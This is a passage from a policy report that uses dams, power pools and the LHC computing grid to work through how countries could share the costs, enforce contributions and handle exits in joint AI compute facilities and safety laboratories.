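Mali, Mauritania and Senegal agreed to pay fixed percentages of the cost of their joint works on the Senegal River, including the Manantali dam in Mali. After the droughts of the 1970s, they had planned a programme to generate 800 gigawatt-hours of hydropower a year, irrigate 375,000 hectares and make 800 kilometres of the river navigable, according to the French development agency (AFD, 2008). Almost all the irrigable land was in Senegal and Mauritania, while landlocked Mali had the most to gain from a shipping route to the sea.

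| Country | Share of the cost of joint works | Share of Manantali's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | 35.3% | 52% |
| Mauritania | 22.6% | 15% |
| Senegal | 42.1% | 33% |

On electricity alone, Mali has by far the best deal. The percentages make sense only if the other two countries get their irrigation. Farmers have irrigated far less land than the planners expected, and by 2008 the countries had not developed the shipping route. The electricity also came late. According to SOGEM (2017), the company through which the three states own the power station, the dam was finished in 1988 and cost €311 million, while the power project cost €335 million and began selling electricity in 2002.

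Fixed shares spared the three governments a yearly argument over how much each had gained, but they also kept the split tied to forecasts from the 1970s. Fixed shares don't guarantee payment either. In 2025 Mali still owed SOGEM more than $94 million, according to Africanews' *Mali urged to pay enormous outstanding debt for regional hydroelectric dam* (2025).

A compute partnership might also build one machine for several purposes, such as weather forecasting, language models and defence. If it fixed each country's share of the cost based on the expected value of all three uses and one use failed, the country that had expected to gain most from that use would overpay. The partners could limit the overpayment by resetting the shares whenever they replaced the chips.

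### PJM's flat charge for its largest lines

The American pool PJM began on the east coast and later expanded west to Chicago. Eastern power stations are often far from their customers, so eastern utilities prefer lines of 500 kilovolts or more, which carry power efficiently over long distances. Chicago is surrounded by power stations and mostly uses 345-kilovolt lines. PJM charged utilities for smaller new lines according to how much each would benefit, but for the largest lines it proposed to raise every utility's rates by the same amount. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, estimated that it would pay $480 million towards one eastern project, though it might have paid nothing under the rule for smaller lines.

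The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sold between states, approved the flat charge for three reasons: some eastern utilities had shared costs this way since 1967, measuring benefits was difficult and would lead to lawsuits, and large lines made the whole network more reliable, which helped everyone.

A federal appeals court rejected all three of FERC's reasons for charging Chicago for 500-kilovolt lines. Posner (2009), writing for the majority in *Illinois Commerce Commission v. FERC*, said that an old agreement among eastern utilities did not justify the charge. FERC had not shown that benefits were harder to measure for a 500-kilovolt line than for a 345-kilovolt one. Its reliability figures compared 500-kilovolt lines with 138- and 230-kilovolt lines, but not with the 345-kilovolt lines that Chicago prefers. FERC's lawyer conceded that charging Commonwealth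 Edison $480 million would be unreasonable if the utility gained only $1 million.

Posner said the court would accept an estimate of benefits that was off by millions, perhaps even by a hundred million dollars, if FERC had a plausible reason to think the benefits were "at least roughly commensurate" with each utility's share of sales. FERC failed this lenient test because it had hardly tried to estimate what Chicago would gain.

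Judge Richard Cudahy disagreed about the large lines. Fifteen of PJM's 17 members supported sharing the cost, and Cudahy thought a simple charge would get lines built without fruitless arguments. This is a serious argument for flat charges, since a member that overpays a little for a useful line may still be better off than without it. The argument is weaker when one member would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for almost no benefit.

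The same ruling also settled a dispute relevant to any federation of national computers. American Electric Power, whose lines run through Ohio, wanted other members to help pay for lines it had built before PJM existed as a regional organisation. The court refused because the company had built them for its own customers and had already spent the money. The company could charge the full cost of new lines, since otherwise companies would have little reason to build lines that helped their neighbours.

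On that reasoning, a country that brings an existing supercomputer into a federation should not charge its partners for the original purchase. But chips are scarcer than space on an old power line, and the owner gives up computing time whenever a partner uses the machine. The owner will also have to replace it soon. A fair price would cover running costs and the value of the lost time, and partners who wanted access to the next machine would have to help pay for it.

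FERC's Order 1000, a nationwide rule from 2011, adopted the court's test. Regions have to divide the cost of new shared lines roughly in line with estimated benefits, and they cannot charge a utility that receives none. Each region can choose how to measure benefits. For its largest new lines, PJM settled on a compromise that divides half the cost by each utility's share of demand and half by estimated use.

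The dispute over the older lines continued. FERC reaffirmed the flat charge for projects approved before February 2013, and the court sent the matter back to FERC a second time in *Illinois Commerce Commission v. FERC* (Posner, 2014). The parties settled in 2018, 13 years after the case began at FERC. A compute partnership would have gone through three generations of chips in that time.

### Data centres and the price of spare capacity

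PJM's latest cost dispute is about data centres. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year, and every winning station gets the price of the most expensive one PJM needs. Utilities split the bill roughly according to their customers' peak demand.

A small increase in demand can raise everyone's costs. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity at $10 each, and a newcomer adds 5 units, which raises the price to $20. The total rises from $1,000 to $2,100. Because everyone pays the same price per unit, the newcomer pays only $100 of the increase and the existing customers pay the other $1,000.

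PJM's capacity auction for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. The next two auctions both ended at a price cap that PJM had agreed with Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, after he filed a complaint. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the cost of the three auctions, to existing and expected data centres. Retirements of old plants and changes in how PJM counts reserves also pushed prices up.

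In September 2025 Shapiro threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM unless PJM changed, and governors of other states demanded more say in running it. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power stations under 15-year contracts. PJM's board agreed to pursue an emergency purchase of capacity but put off deciding who would pay until further talks.

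A shared AI facility could cause the same resentment in its host state, or across the border if the host belongs to a power pool. The partners could avoid much of this by paying for the new power supply themselves and committing to do so in the founding agreement, before local households' bills rose. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, power stations to supply the 470 megawatts of computing in the Centre for Future Generations' plan would cost around $1.2 billion, or less than 4 per cent of the plan's budget.

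### Three countries and one machine

Economists have treated the same problem as one of bargaining. In Gately's 1974 study of southern India, Kerala–Mysore would have needed compensation to join a shared plan willingly. Any plan that saves money overall can fund such compensation from the savings, but the partners still have to decide how much each should receive.

Suppose countries A, B and C each need a computing site, and they estimate the cost of every possible arrangement:

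| Who builds together | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| A alone | 6 |
| B alone | 4 |
| C alone | 2 |
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 7 |
| B and C | 5.5 |
| All three | 9 |

Three separate sites would cost $12 billion in total, so a joint site costing $9 billion saves $3 billion. If the three split the $9 billion equally, C would pay $3 billion, though it could build its own site for $2 billion. B and C together would pay $6 billion, though they could build a shared site for $5.5 billion.

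Dividing the cost in proportion to what each country would spend alone works better. The ratio is 6 to 4 to 2, so A pays $4.5 billion, B $3 billion and C $1.5 billion, and every country saves a quarter. However, this rule ignores what the countries could save by working in pairs. A and B would save $2 billion together, while B and C would save only $0.5 billion, so A is a much more useful partner to B than C is.

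The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, takes the pairs into account. Imagine the countries joining one at a time, with each paying whatever it adds to the cost. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
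| B, C, A | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Average | 4.67 | 2.92 | 1.42 |

In the first row, A joins first and pays $6 billion for its own site. Adding B raises the total cost to $8 billion, so B pays $2 billion. Adding C raises it to $9 billion, so C pays $1 billion. The payments in each row add up to $9 billion, and so do the averages.

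No country or pair could pay less by building separately. A and B together pay $7.58 billion, compared with $8 billion if they built without C. A and C pay $6.08 billion instead of $7 billion, and B and C pay $4.33 billion instead of $5.5 billion. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the core. The Shapley value is not always in the core, so partners would have to check it with their own figures.

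Kristiansen, Muñoz and colleagues applied the method to three planned power links in the North Sea, using a model that also predicted which power stations companies would build once the links existed. In an earlier version of the study, Kristiansen (2017) found that the Shapley shares left every country better off than it would have been in any smaller group. The model assumes perfect competition, which is optimistic for electricity markets, but the result suggests the method can work for real projects as well as invented ones.

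### The propensity to disrupt

Gately considered the division from the point of view of a member thinking of leaving. A member's propensity to disrupt is the amount the others would lose if it left, divided by the amount it would lose itself. If the number is high, the member could do the others a lot of damage while losing little itself, so its threat to leave is strong.

Suppose B and C persuaded A to pay $5.8 billion of the $9 billion. If A left, it would spend $6 billion on its own site, a loss of only $0.2 billion. B and C's bill would rise from $3.2 billion to $5.5 billion, a loss of $2.3 billion. A's propensity to disrupt would be 2.3 divided by 0.2, or 11.5, and A would probably soon ask for a better deal.

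With the Shapley shares the threats are much closer together:

| Country | Others lose if it leaves ($ billion) | It loses ($ billion) | Propensity to disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The partners could also choose shares that give each country the same propensity, which is 0.83 in this example. A would then pay $4.64 billion, B $2.91 billion and C $1.45 billion. Each country's share differs by less than $40 million between the two methods. Governments could easily lose more than that in computing time while arguing over which method to adopt.

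Both methods assume that members care only about money. A country that wants the site on its own soil, or that does not want a neighbour to have a frontier model, may reject a deal that would leave it better off financially.

### Arguing about the estimates

Every number in the first table of the example is an estimate, and each country knows more about its own alternatives than the others do. Suppose B would really spend $4 billion alone but claims it would spend only $3.5 billion. With the other estimates unchanged, B's Shapley share falls from $2.92 billion to $2.75 billion. B saves about $167 million, and A and C each pay about $83 million more. If shares were proportional to stand-alone cost, B would save about $261 million, so the Shapley value reduces the gain from understating costs in this example but does not remove it.

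It also needs many more estimates. Three countries have seven possible arrangements to price. The six members of the Central American market would have 63, and the 27 members of the EU would have more than 134 million. Large groups would need a model to generate the estimates, and their members would disagree about the model.

Power-line planners already have trouble measuring everything a new line is worth. *Transmission Benefits and Cost Allocation under Ambiguity* (2024) points out that some of their programs represent power flows in detail but have no economic criteria, while others simulate market prices with a fixed set of power stations, so neither kind is enough on its own.

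Judge Cudahy of the Seventh Circuit dissented again in the 2014 PJM case, *Illinois Commerce Commission v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, because he thought the court was looking for a mathematical answer that did not exist. He called the idea "a complete illusion" and suggested that cost-benefit analysis could make dubious numbers look reliable. That goes too far, because even a rough estimate could have shown whether Chicago was likely to gain $1 million or $480 million. But Cudahy was right that better estimates would not settle a dispute between members who expected to gain from disagreeing.

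A compute partnership could hire an independent assessor to estimate what each member's alternatives would cost before the partners chose a cost-sharing rule. Members would then find it harder to tell whether to overstate or understate those costs. PJM's compromise, which divides costs half by size and half by use, is also sensible because a member that manipulates one measure changes only half its bill.

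### What the compute proposals would charge

A shared computer has an advantage over a power line because its operator can allocate time in proportion to payment. The partners don't need to estimate how much each will benefit, since each decides how much time to buy. EuroHPC already works largely this way, whether the EU pays towards a gigafactory's equipment or makes a guaranteed purchase. In the example, the Shapley shares would give A about 52 per cent of the time, B 32 per cent and C 16 per cent.

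This stops working when the members want a finished model or published research, because one member's use takes nothing away from another's. Abecassis and colleagues give no formula for members' contributions. CERN bases contributions on the size of each member's economy, which would be a reasonable starting point for a shared model. A bigger economy has more people and companies to use the model, and governments already publish the figures. The case for this approach is even stronger for a safety laboratory, since countries would receive its published findings whether they paid or not.

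The think tank's researchers suggest that host countries pay for their own infrastructure, under the territorial rule. Land, jobs and reliable power might justify a higher share for the host. At ITER, the fusion project, the EU pays about 45 per cent as host and the other six members pay about 9 per cent each. If several countries want the site, the others could ask them to bid for it and use the winning bid to reduce everyone else's share.

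The American-led plans differ most over how much allies would pay. In Forethought's plan, the eight smaller founders could owe $150 billion for a single training run. In Belfield's, allies would pay by tier, as partners in the F-35 programme do. In the Carnegie coalition, companies would pay for most of the data centres, so governments would have the smallest costs to divide. They would still have to decide who pays for the new power stations and lines, as PJM's members have had to.

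Countries that choose not to share a compute facility pay AI developers' prices instead. A subscription charges each country for what it uses and avoids negotiation with neighbours, but the supplier decides how much of its training cost to recover from each customer. Leicht's framework agreements would give governments some bargaining power over that price.

### Paying for chips that last four years

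SIEPAC's lenders could offer loans of 20 to 40 years because the line will probably last at least that long. If C borrowed its $1.42 billion share at 6 per cent, the rate the IDB charged on its ordinary loans, it would repay about $111 million a year over 25 years. If C spent the whole sum on chips and had to repay it within their four-year life, it would owe about $409 million a year. If it spread the chip loan over 25 years to lower the payments, it would still be paying for the first machine in year 24, when the partners would be replacing it for the sixth time.

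Partners could finance long-lived infrastructure and chips separately. Buildings, cooling and power connections last long enough for long loans and fixed cost shares, as at Manantali. Members would need to commit money for chips one generation at a time and recalculate their shares at each purchase.

Ageing also affects what latecomers should pay. If a country identical to C joined two years into the machine's four-year life, spreading the cost evenly would set its entry price at half of $1.42 billion, or about $710 million. But if the chips lost 40 per cent of their value each year, that share would by then be worth only about $510 million. The founders would reasonably want extra for having taken the risk, and the newcomer could reply, much as the court told American Electric Power, that the founders had bought the machine for themselves.

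The members' alternatives change quickly too. If C could rent similar computing for $1.3 billion at renewal, it would no longer pay $1.42 billion. A and B would still gain from keeping C at any price above $1 billion, the amount C adds to the cost of their own site. They should therefore offer C a discount, even though it owes more under the formula.

Central America took about nine years to replace an interim cost-sharing formula for its regional power line, and customers kept using the line in the meantime. A delay that long would outlast two generations of chips. If partners cannot agree on each country's benefits by the time they have to order chips, they could charge each member for the hours it reserves and correct any overpayment in the next purchase.

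## Members who take more than they give

Even a fair formula for dividing costs fails if some members don't deliver their share, which economists call free-riding. Members of power pools free-ride by keeping too little spare capacity, taking more power than they scheduled, or leaving bills unpaid.

### Too little reserve

Suppose three countries each have a largest power plant of 300 megawatts. If they share reserves, each needs to hold only 100 megawatts instead of 300.

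Suppose country C stops holding its 100 megawatts of reserve. At an assumed $50,000 per megawatt a year, C saves $5 million a year, and on most days nobody notices. If C's plant then fails, A and B send C their 200 megawatts. If A's plant fails, A has only 200 megawatts to draw on and may have to cut off customers. A and B could close the gap by holding 150 megawatts each, but then C would have full cover without holding any reserve.

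The Western Power Pool, an association of grid operators in western North America, has detailed rules against this. Under Western Power Pool's *Reserve Sharing Program Documentation* (2026), each member's basic obligation is:

2 × the pool's largest possible single loss × (the member's generation + demand) ÷ (the whole pool's generation + demand)

All the figures are averages for the previous calendar year. If the three countries were the same size, they would hold 600 megawatts in total, or 200 each. Each would hold a third less than it would alone, compared with two thirds less under the simpler rule. However, the larger reserve allows for one member defaulting, because A and B would still have 400 megawatts between them if C held nothing.

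The pool's computer updates the obligations at least every six seconds. If the members' reserves fall short of the required total, it divides the shortfall among them in proportion to their obligations. With C holding nothing, the shortfall is 200 megawatts, so the computer assigns each member another 67. A and B then have to hold 267 each, while C still holds nothing. This protects the grid quickly, but A and B have to carry part of C's share until the pool deals with C.

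C benefits less than it would under the simpler rule, though, because members can request help only with the part of a loss that exceeds their own obligation. If C lost its 300-megawatt plant, it could request at most 100 megawatts and would have to buy the other 200 or cut off customers. Two members also cannot both count the same share of a jointly owned plant.

The pool grades how members respond when a plant fails. A member that requests help gets 50 points for bringing its supply and demand back into line within 15 minutes, and another 10 for each minute it stays there, up to 50 more. It loses 10 points for each minute it delays its request beyond the first four. Members that send help have 10 minutes to bring their own systems back into line. The pool averages the scores for each quarter, and anything below 95 is a fail. A member with nine perfect responses would just pass if it scored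 50 on a tenth, but fail if it scored 40. If a quarter has fewer than ten events, they carry over into the next, so one bad day can't fail a member that is seldom called on.

| Failed quarters in a row | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Official letter and a plan to fix the problem |
| 2 | Letter to a named company executive and a new plan |
| 3 | Warning that another failure will mean extra reserves |
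| 4 | Extra reserves for a quarter, with help only for losses larger than the increased obligation |
| 5 | Members vote on removal |

At the fourth step, the member must hold reserves equal to 150 per cent of its normal obligation, or enough to cover its own largest loss if that is less. It must still help the others. This penalty is well chosen because, unlike a fine, it gives the pool the reserve it was missing.

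The scheme is also slow. The pool analyses each quarter's scores in the next quarter and changes the penalty in the quarter after that. A member that failed every quarter from January would not have to hold extra reserves until April of the following year. That fifteen-month delay is tolerable for power stations that run for decades, but it is nearly a third of the life of an AI chip. The penalties are also new. The programme documents go back to 2006, but the penalties took effect only on 1 July 2024, according to Northwest Power Pool's *Reserve Sharing Program Documentation* (2024), which uses the pool's older name.

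SAPP has a similar reserve rule but weaker means of enforcing it. USAID's *SAPP Guidelines for New Entrants* (2021) explains that members must jointly hold reserves equal to 150 per cent of the output of the largest generating unit in service, all available within ten minutes. Members must also help one another in an emergency, but only for six hours. After that, the member in trouble has to find another supplier or cut off customers.

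The national utilities of South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe also balance supply and demand for groups of countries, and the other members pay them for it. According to the Southern African Power Pool (SAPP)'s *Annual Report 2022* (2022), one of the three failed the pool's standard for routine control in 2020/21, and another failed its standard for recovering from disturbances. SAPP sent out congratulatory letters, warning letters and fines "as applicable", but the report does not show who received what. In the year to March 2022, members reported 62 disturbances on the shared grid. They attributed three to insufficient reserves, compared with 13 to birds and broken insulators.

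Reserves can still be thin. One evening in May 2026, demand was rising and the grid's frequency had already slipped from the normal 50 hertz to about 49.7. A South African unit producing 536 megawatts then failed, and the frequency dropped to 49.44 hertz, according to the Southern African Power Pool's *SAPP Monthly Report May 2026* (2026). Operators had to call on customers who had agreed to cut their demand at once.

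Weak enforcement follows from how SAPP works. Elabbas notes in *Regional Institutions of African Power Pools* that national utilities agree the pool's rules among themselves, and that the regional association of regulators has no authority to enforce them. Elabbas thinks this makes it harder to coordinate reserves. The problem may soon grow, because a line between Zambia and Tanzania is due to connect SAPP to the Eastern Africa Power Pool in 2028. In March 2026, according to SAPP, a joint team was working out how the two pools could harmonise their reserves. The pools will also have to decide what happens to a member that ignores the common rule.

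### Taking more than scheduled

From mid-January to early March 2018, many electric clocks in Europe ran slow. Clocks in ovens and radios often keep time by counting the cycles of the electricity supply. The continental grid is supposed to average 50 cycles a second, but over those 50 days it averaged 49.996, which left the clocks almost six minutes behind.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the problem to Serbia and Kosovo, which blamed each other. Kosovo was using more electricity than it generated or bought. Serbia's grid operator was responsible for balancing an area that included Kosovo, but it did not make up the difference. The dispute was largely political. Serbia does not recognise Kosovo's independence, and consumers in the mainly Serb north of Kosovo had not paid for electricity since the war of 1999.

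By early March the missing energy totaled 113 gigawatt-hours, an average shortfall of about 94 megawatts. At an assumed €50 per megawatt-hour, it was worth less than €6 million. Europe's grid operators had the money and the engineering to solve this in a day, but they could not agree on who was responsible. ENTSO-E appealed to governments, and the shortfall stopped in March. In 2020 a new agreement provided a more lasting solution by making Kosovo's operator responsible for balancing its own system.

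India tried to discourage overuse with prices. Under its system of unscheduled interchange charges, a state that drew more power than it had scheduled paid a price that rose as the grid's frequency fell. Extra power would cost a lot during a shortage and little or nothing during a surplus.

On 30 July 2012, a blackout hit northern India, where more than 300 million people live. The next day, the northern, eastern and north-eastern grids all failed, in an area with more than 600 million people. Several northern states had been drawing more power than they were scheduled to. A weak monsoon had increased demand for power to run irrigation pumps, and the state control rooms did not cut consumption enough when the regional control centre told them to. The government's enquiry also blamed other causes. Several important lines were out of service, western states were putting more power into the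 grid than planned, and a protection device disconnected a heavily loaded line that had no fault.

The price rule depended on frequency, which is a good measure of whether the whole grid has enough power but doesn't show whether a particular line is overloaded. Just before the first collapse, the frequency was only slightly low, so the charge gave northern states little reason to stop overdrawing. The enquiry recommended phasing out the use of these charges to control frequency. In 2014 India's regulator introduced limits on how far a state could depart from its schedule, whatever the frequency.

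SAPP's price rule has the same weakness. When one of the pool's three control areas takes more power than scheduled, it can return the first 25 megawatts later, at a similar time of day or week. According to USAID, the price for anything above that starts at the day-ahead market price and rises as the frequency falls, up to the cost of running diesel generators. The rule discourages a control area from drawing extra power from its neighbours during a general shortage but does little to protect an overloaded line. In February 2026 the pool's committees were discussing how to improve the handling of imbalances and the charges for balancing services.

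### Not paying the bill

Some utilities take the power they are entitled to and then don't pay for it. In mid-2019 Zimbabwe's state utility owed Eskom about $33 million, and it paid $10 million of that while negotiating for more supply. Nigeria's electricity regulator reported that the country's four foreign customers, in Benin, Niger and Togo, had paid nothing towards invoices of about $14 million for the first quarter of 2024. Mali owes more than $94 million to SOGEM, which runs the Manantali power station.

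Sellers have tried several remedies:

- **Cutting off the customer.** This stops the debt growing, but the seller loses a buyer, and a hospital across the border may lose its power. It is especially difficult at Manantali because Mali owns part of SOGEM and the dam is on its territory.
- **Payment plans.** Zimbabwe agreed to pay Eskom in instalments. A plan like this keeps power flowing, but depends on the same utility that failed to pay before.
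- **Guarantees.** A bank or a government can promise to pay if the buyer doesn't. The utilities that most need a guarantee usually find it hardest to get one at a reasonable price.
- **Prepayment.** The seller takes no risk, but a utility short of cash may have to go without.

Members must deposit enough money to cover their purchases before they can trade in SAPP's competitive markets. The market operator stands between buyer and seller, so neither has to trust the other. The deposits are manageable. These markets traded $11.1 million of electricity in May 2026, so a utility that bought a tenth of it would need roughly $250,000 on deposit to cover a week's purchases.

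Prepayment may have helped the markets grow from 0.2 per cent of SAPP's trade in 2012/13 to 33.5 per cent in 2018/19, though they also expanded during those years. The rest was traded under bilateral contracts, which leave sellers to protect themselves.

A compute partnership should require a similar deposit. Members could pay a year's running costs in advance, and the operator could suspend the account of any member that didn't top up its deposit. Suspension wouldn't cut off power to anyone's home, so the operator could do this with fewer qualms than an electricity company. The purchase of the machine is harder to protect. If a member drops out after the partners have ordered the chips, the others have to cover its share of the cost or accept a smaller machine, so each member should put its share in a joint account before the order is placed.

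### Padded requests, old chips and late pledges

The operator of a shared computer can prevent overdrawing by limiting how many chips each member uses, but a member can still waste chips by reserving more than it needs. In *FAIR-Compute*, a study of British research computing (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), the operators of shared machines described users who routinely overstated how long their jobs would take, some to be safe and others to gain an advantage.

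Zachariadis and colleagues distinguish occupancy, the capacity that users have reserved, from utilisation, the capacity doing useful work. Suppose a member reserves 5,000 chips for a month but keeps only 2,000 busy. This keeps 3,000 chips, or about 2.2 million chip-hours, from the other members, but an occupancy record would count all 5,000 as used. The researchers recommend that operators compare what users requested with what they used. In a multinational facility, the operator could lend the idle chips to others and reduce the next booking of a member that repeatedly reserved more than it used.

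The operator would need good records to do this. The researchers asked British computing services for anonymised job logs but could not get any in time because of privacy rules, administrative hurdles and a lack of staff time. The Western Power Pool can grade its members because they send it data every few seconds. A compute partnership should agree on disclosure rules before the first dispute, when members don't yet have anything to hide.

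Members of a federation have more ways to cheat. A member might count 10,000 old chips as equal to 10,000 new ones that are three times as fast. It might also deliver late. Suppose a country promises 6,000 chips for January and installs them a year later. At the price in the Centre for Future Generations' budget, the chips would have cost about €195 million in January. If the price fell by 40 per cent over the year, the country would save €78 million by waiting, and its partners would lose 52.6 million chip-hours.

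Federations also give members a reason to send their jobs to other members' machines. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a system in which users could move jobs to whichever site would finish them soonest. This could minimise the average delay, but it could also concentrate work at the receiving site, whose own users might suffer. A federation therefore needs to limit incoming jobs or require some form of repayment. Otherwise, the countries with the best machines will have reason to close them to outsiders.

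### How the collider's computing grid counts contributions

Particle physicists have already had to solve some of these problems. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which stores and processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, connects about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. National funding agencies pay for the centres, so the grid is effectively a federation.

Each year the grid goes through the same steps:

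1. The experiments at the collider estimate how much processing and storage they will need.
2. An independent group of experts checks the estimates, which discourages the experiments from padding them.
3. Funding agencies pledge what their centres will provide in the year starting on 1 April.
4. A board of the funding agencies meets twice a year and compares the pledges with the requirements.

The computing grid's founding memorandum is not legally binding, and there are no fines for missing a pledge. Agencies mostly contribute because their own physicists need the results and because other agencies can see who has fallen short. Institutes must also contribute money and work to remain members of an experiment, and only members can sign its papers as authors. That gives a national agency a reason to keep contributing even when its budget is tight. A compute partnership between rival governments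 would probably have less goodwill to rely on.

The grid needs a common unit to compare pledges. Counting processors doesn't work, because centres buy different models in different years. From 2009 the grid used HEP-SPEC06, a benchmark built from general-purpose test programs, but it became a less accurate measure of the grid's actual work as physics software and processors changed. In 2023 the grid replaced it with HEPScore23, which runs seven programs taken from the experiments' own software.

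HEPScore23 combines the seven results into one number using a geometric mean, which limits how much one very good result can raise the score. A machine twice as fast as another on one program and equal on the other six would score only about 10 per cent higher. The grid's managers also set the scale so that the two benchmarks agreed on a reference machine. Centres could therefore keep the old scores for their existing equipment and use the new benchmark for new purchases.

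Under a common benchmark, the member's 10,000 old chips in the earlier example would count as 3,333 new ones. A federation could also count each chip only from the day it passes the test, which would deal with late pledges. A late member might then follow the Western Power Pool's rule and supply 150 per cent of its pledge until it had caught up. The country that delivered 6,000 chips one year late would supply 9,000 for the next two years.

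A benchmark for AI would have to test more than individual chips, because a cluster with slow links could do badly in a large training run even if each chip scored well. Physicists largely avoid this problem because they can analyse most particle collisions separately, so even a small, old machine contributes something. A federation would probably need separate scores for training a large model, running finished models and handling many small experiments. Members would have to agree how much each score should count, and each would have a reason to favour the work its own machine did best.

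ACCESS, an American programme that gives researchers time on public supercomputers, already uses benchmarks to convert credits from one kind of machine to another. With a tested exchange rate, EuroHPC could start crediting states for the time they lend without accepting each government's own valuation of that time.

### Findings that nobody can withhold

A partnership can deny machine time, access to a model or a vote to a country that does not pay. This makes free-riding manageable for the proposed frontier laboratories, as long as they keep their models secure. Free-riding is much harder to manage at a laboratory that does only safety research and publishes its results, because every country can read them whether it paid or not.

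Suppose ten countries each consider paying $100 million a year towards such a laboratory, and every dollar it spends on research is worth 30 cents to each of them. If all ten pay, the laboratory spends $1 billion and each country gets $300 million in benefits. But each country's own contribution brings it only $30 million of those benefits, so it would be $70 million better off letting the others pay.

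| Countries paying | Laboratory's budget ($ million) | Net gain for each payer ($ million) | Net gain for each non-payer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | – |
| 9 | 900 | 170 | 270 |
| 4 | 400 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 300 | −10 | 90 |

Four of the ten countries could fund a small laboratory and each gain slightly more than it spent. Each of the other six would gain six times as much as each payer without spending anything. If one of the four left, the remaining three would be better off closing the laboratory. The example assumes that research is worth the same to every country and that each extra dollar is as useful as the last, neither of which is likely. A country with large AI companies would probably gain more than one without, and might pay for a laboratory by itself.

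Conditional pledges like those in Brundage's plan, which take effect only once enough others have signed, would help the laboratory get started. If the founders set the minimum at nine, a country that expected exactly eight others to sign would gain $170 million by joining and nothing by refusing. The tenth country could still stay out. The pledges would do less to keep members in. If one left once the laboratory was running, the other eight would still gain by continuing, so a threat to close it would not be credible. Members could reduce the risk of departures by committing several years of funding at the start.

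The laboratory could also offer members benefits that outsiders can't have, such as the commercial inventions that Ho and colleagues would reserve for them. In the example, a member would need private benefits worth $70 million a year to offset what it loses by paying. Machine time is an obvious choice, but it would use up money meant for safety research. If members valued pooled machine time at one and a half times its cost, the laboratory would have to spend about $58 million of each $100 million on it, leaving around $420 million for research. All ten countries would have a reason to pay, and each would gain about $113 million, but the research budget would be less than half of what it would be if they all paid without this incentive.

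The laboratory would do better to offer members less expensive benefits, such as letting them send researchers to work there, help choose its topics, and ask its staff to test a system before a ministry deploys it. Staff time is limited, so the laboratory can reserve it for members without hiding any results. A government about to put AI into its tax office might value a test of that system more than another published paper.

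Withholding the safety findings themselves would usually be a mistake. When C holds no reserve, it uses up what A and B have set aside, but a country that reads a safety paper leaves just as much for everyone else. If its companies build safer systems as a result, the countries that paid for the research benefit too. A safety consortium should therefore worry less about who uses its work than about having enough members to pay for it.

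Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards. The laboratory could share these only with members and the affected developers until there was a fix. Members would have a strong reason to pay for these early warnings, but also a reason to classify too much as dangerous. The laboratory should therefore set a date for publishing each withheld finding and let someone outside the membership decide on any extension.

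## Who controls the site, and who can leave

A partnership can suspend a member that does not pay, but it has much less leverage over a government that controls the police and power lines around the facility. Power pools have dealt with members that cut off a neighbour's electricity, gave notice to leave, or offered a shared project's site to someone else.

### Nigeria's cut to Niger

Soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in late July 2023. ECOWAS, which had set up the West African Power Pool, gave the generals a week to restore him and froze "all service transactions, including energy transactions". Nigeria cut its electricity supply to Niger on 1 August, before the week was up. In 2022, Niger had bought 70 per cent of its electricity from the company that runs Nigeria's Kainji dam, according to Africanews' *Nigeria cuts electricity to Niger after coup* (2023).

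Crisis Group's *ECOWAS, Nigeria and the Niger Coup Sanctions* (2023) describes long blackouts in Niger's main cities, and businesses that closed because they could not find diesel or afford a generator. ECOWAS had exempted food, electricity and fuel when it sanctioned Mali after a 2021 coup, but it did not exempt them for Niger.

Niger's generals stayed in power. Crisis Group found no open public pressure on them, though it warned that nobody can measure opinion reliably under military rule. By late February 2024, ECOWAS had lifted the main sanctions (DW, *How will Niger benefit from lifted ECOWAS sanctions?*, 2024).

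The legal position was unclear. Some observers told Crisis Group that the cut broke decades-old agreements on sharing resources. Others said that Niger often failed to pay, and that the Kandadji dam it was building upstream of Kainji already broke an agreement on the river. A former Nigerian ambassador complained that Nigeria was losing its long-standing leverage over Niger, which now had more reason to finish the dam. In January 2025 Niger left ECOWAS, along with Mali and Burkina Faso.

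The electricity cut badly hurt Niger's shops and households, but its government did not give way. This is only one case, and a less determined government might have. Even so, a small member cannot count on its neighbours to see a cut as pointless. It needs the founding agreement to exempt essential services, because the heads of state who created the pool were the ones who ordered the cut to Niger.

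### Guatemala's ten-year notice

On 12 July 2021 Guatemala gave notice that it would leave the Central American electricity market, where it had made the largest gains from trade. The treaty lets a member leave only ten years after giving notice, so Guatemala must stay until July 2031, according to LTV, a Honduran news outlet.

Fernández (2021), writing as head of Guatemala's electricity regulator, set out Guatemala's grievances in *De la invocación del artículo 38 del Tratado Marco*. The other five countries routinely outvoted Guatemala five to one in the regional regulator and the regional operator, and Guatemala could not appeal within the system. It went to the Central American Court of Justice, which found the regional regulator in default in three cases dating from 2013 and 2015, but the regulator ignored the judgments. Guatemala also proposed rewriting the market's detailed rules,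 and later the treaty itself, but the regional bodies would not discuss either proposal.

Guatemala's energy minister at the time, Alberto Pimentel, blamed mismanagement ("mal manejo") and said that ten years would give the country time to negotiate separate deals with neighbours such as Mexico and Belize, according to Almomento's *Guatemala abandonará tratado regional eléctrico* (2021).

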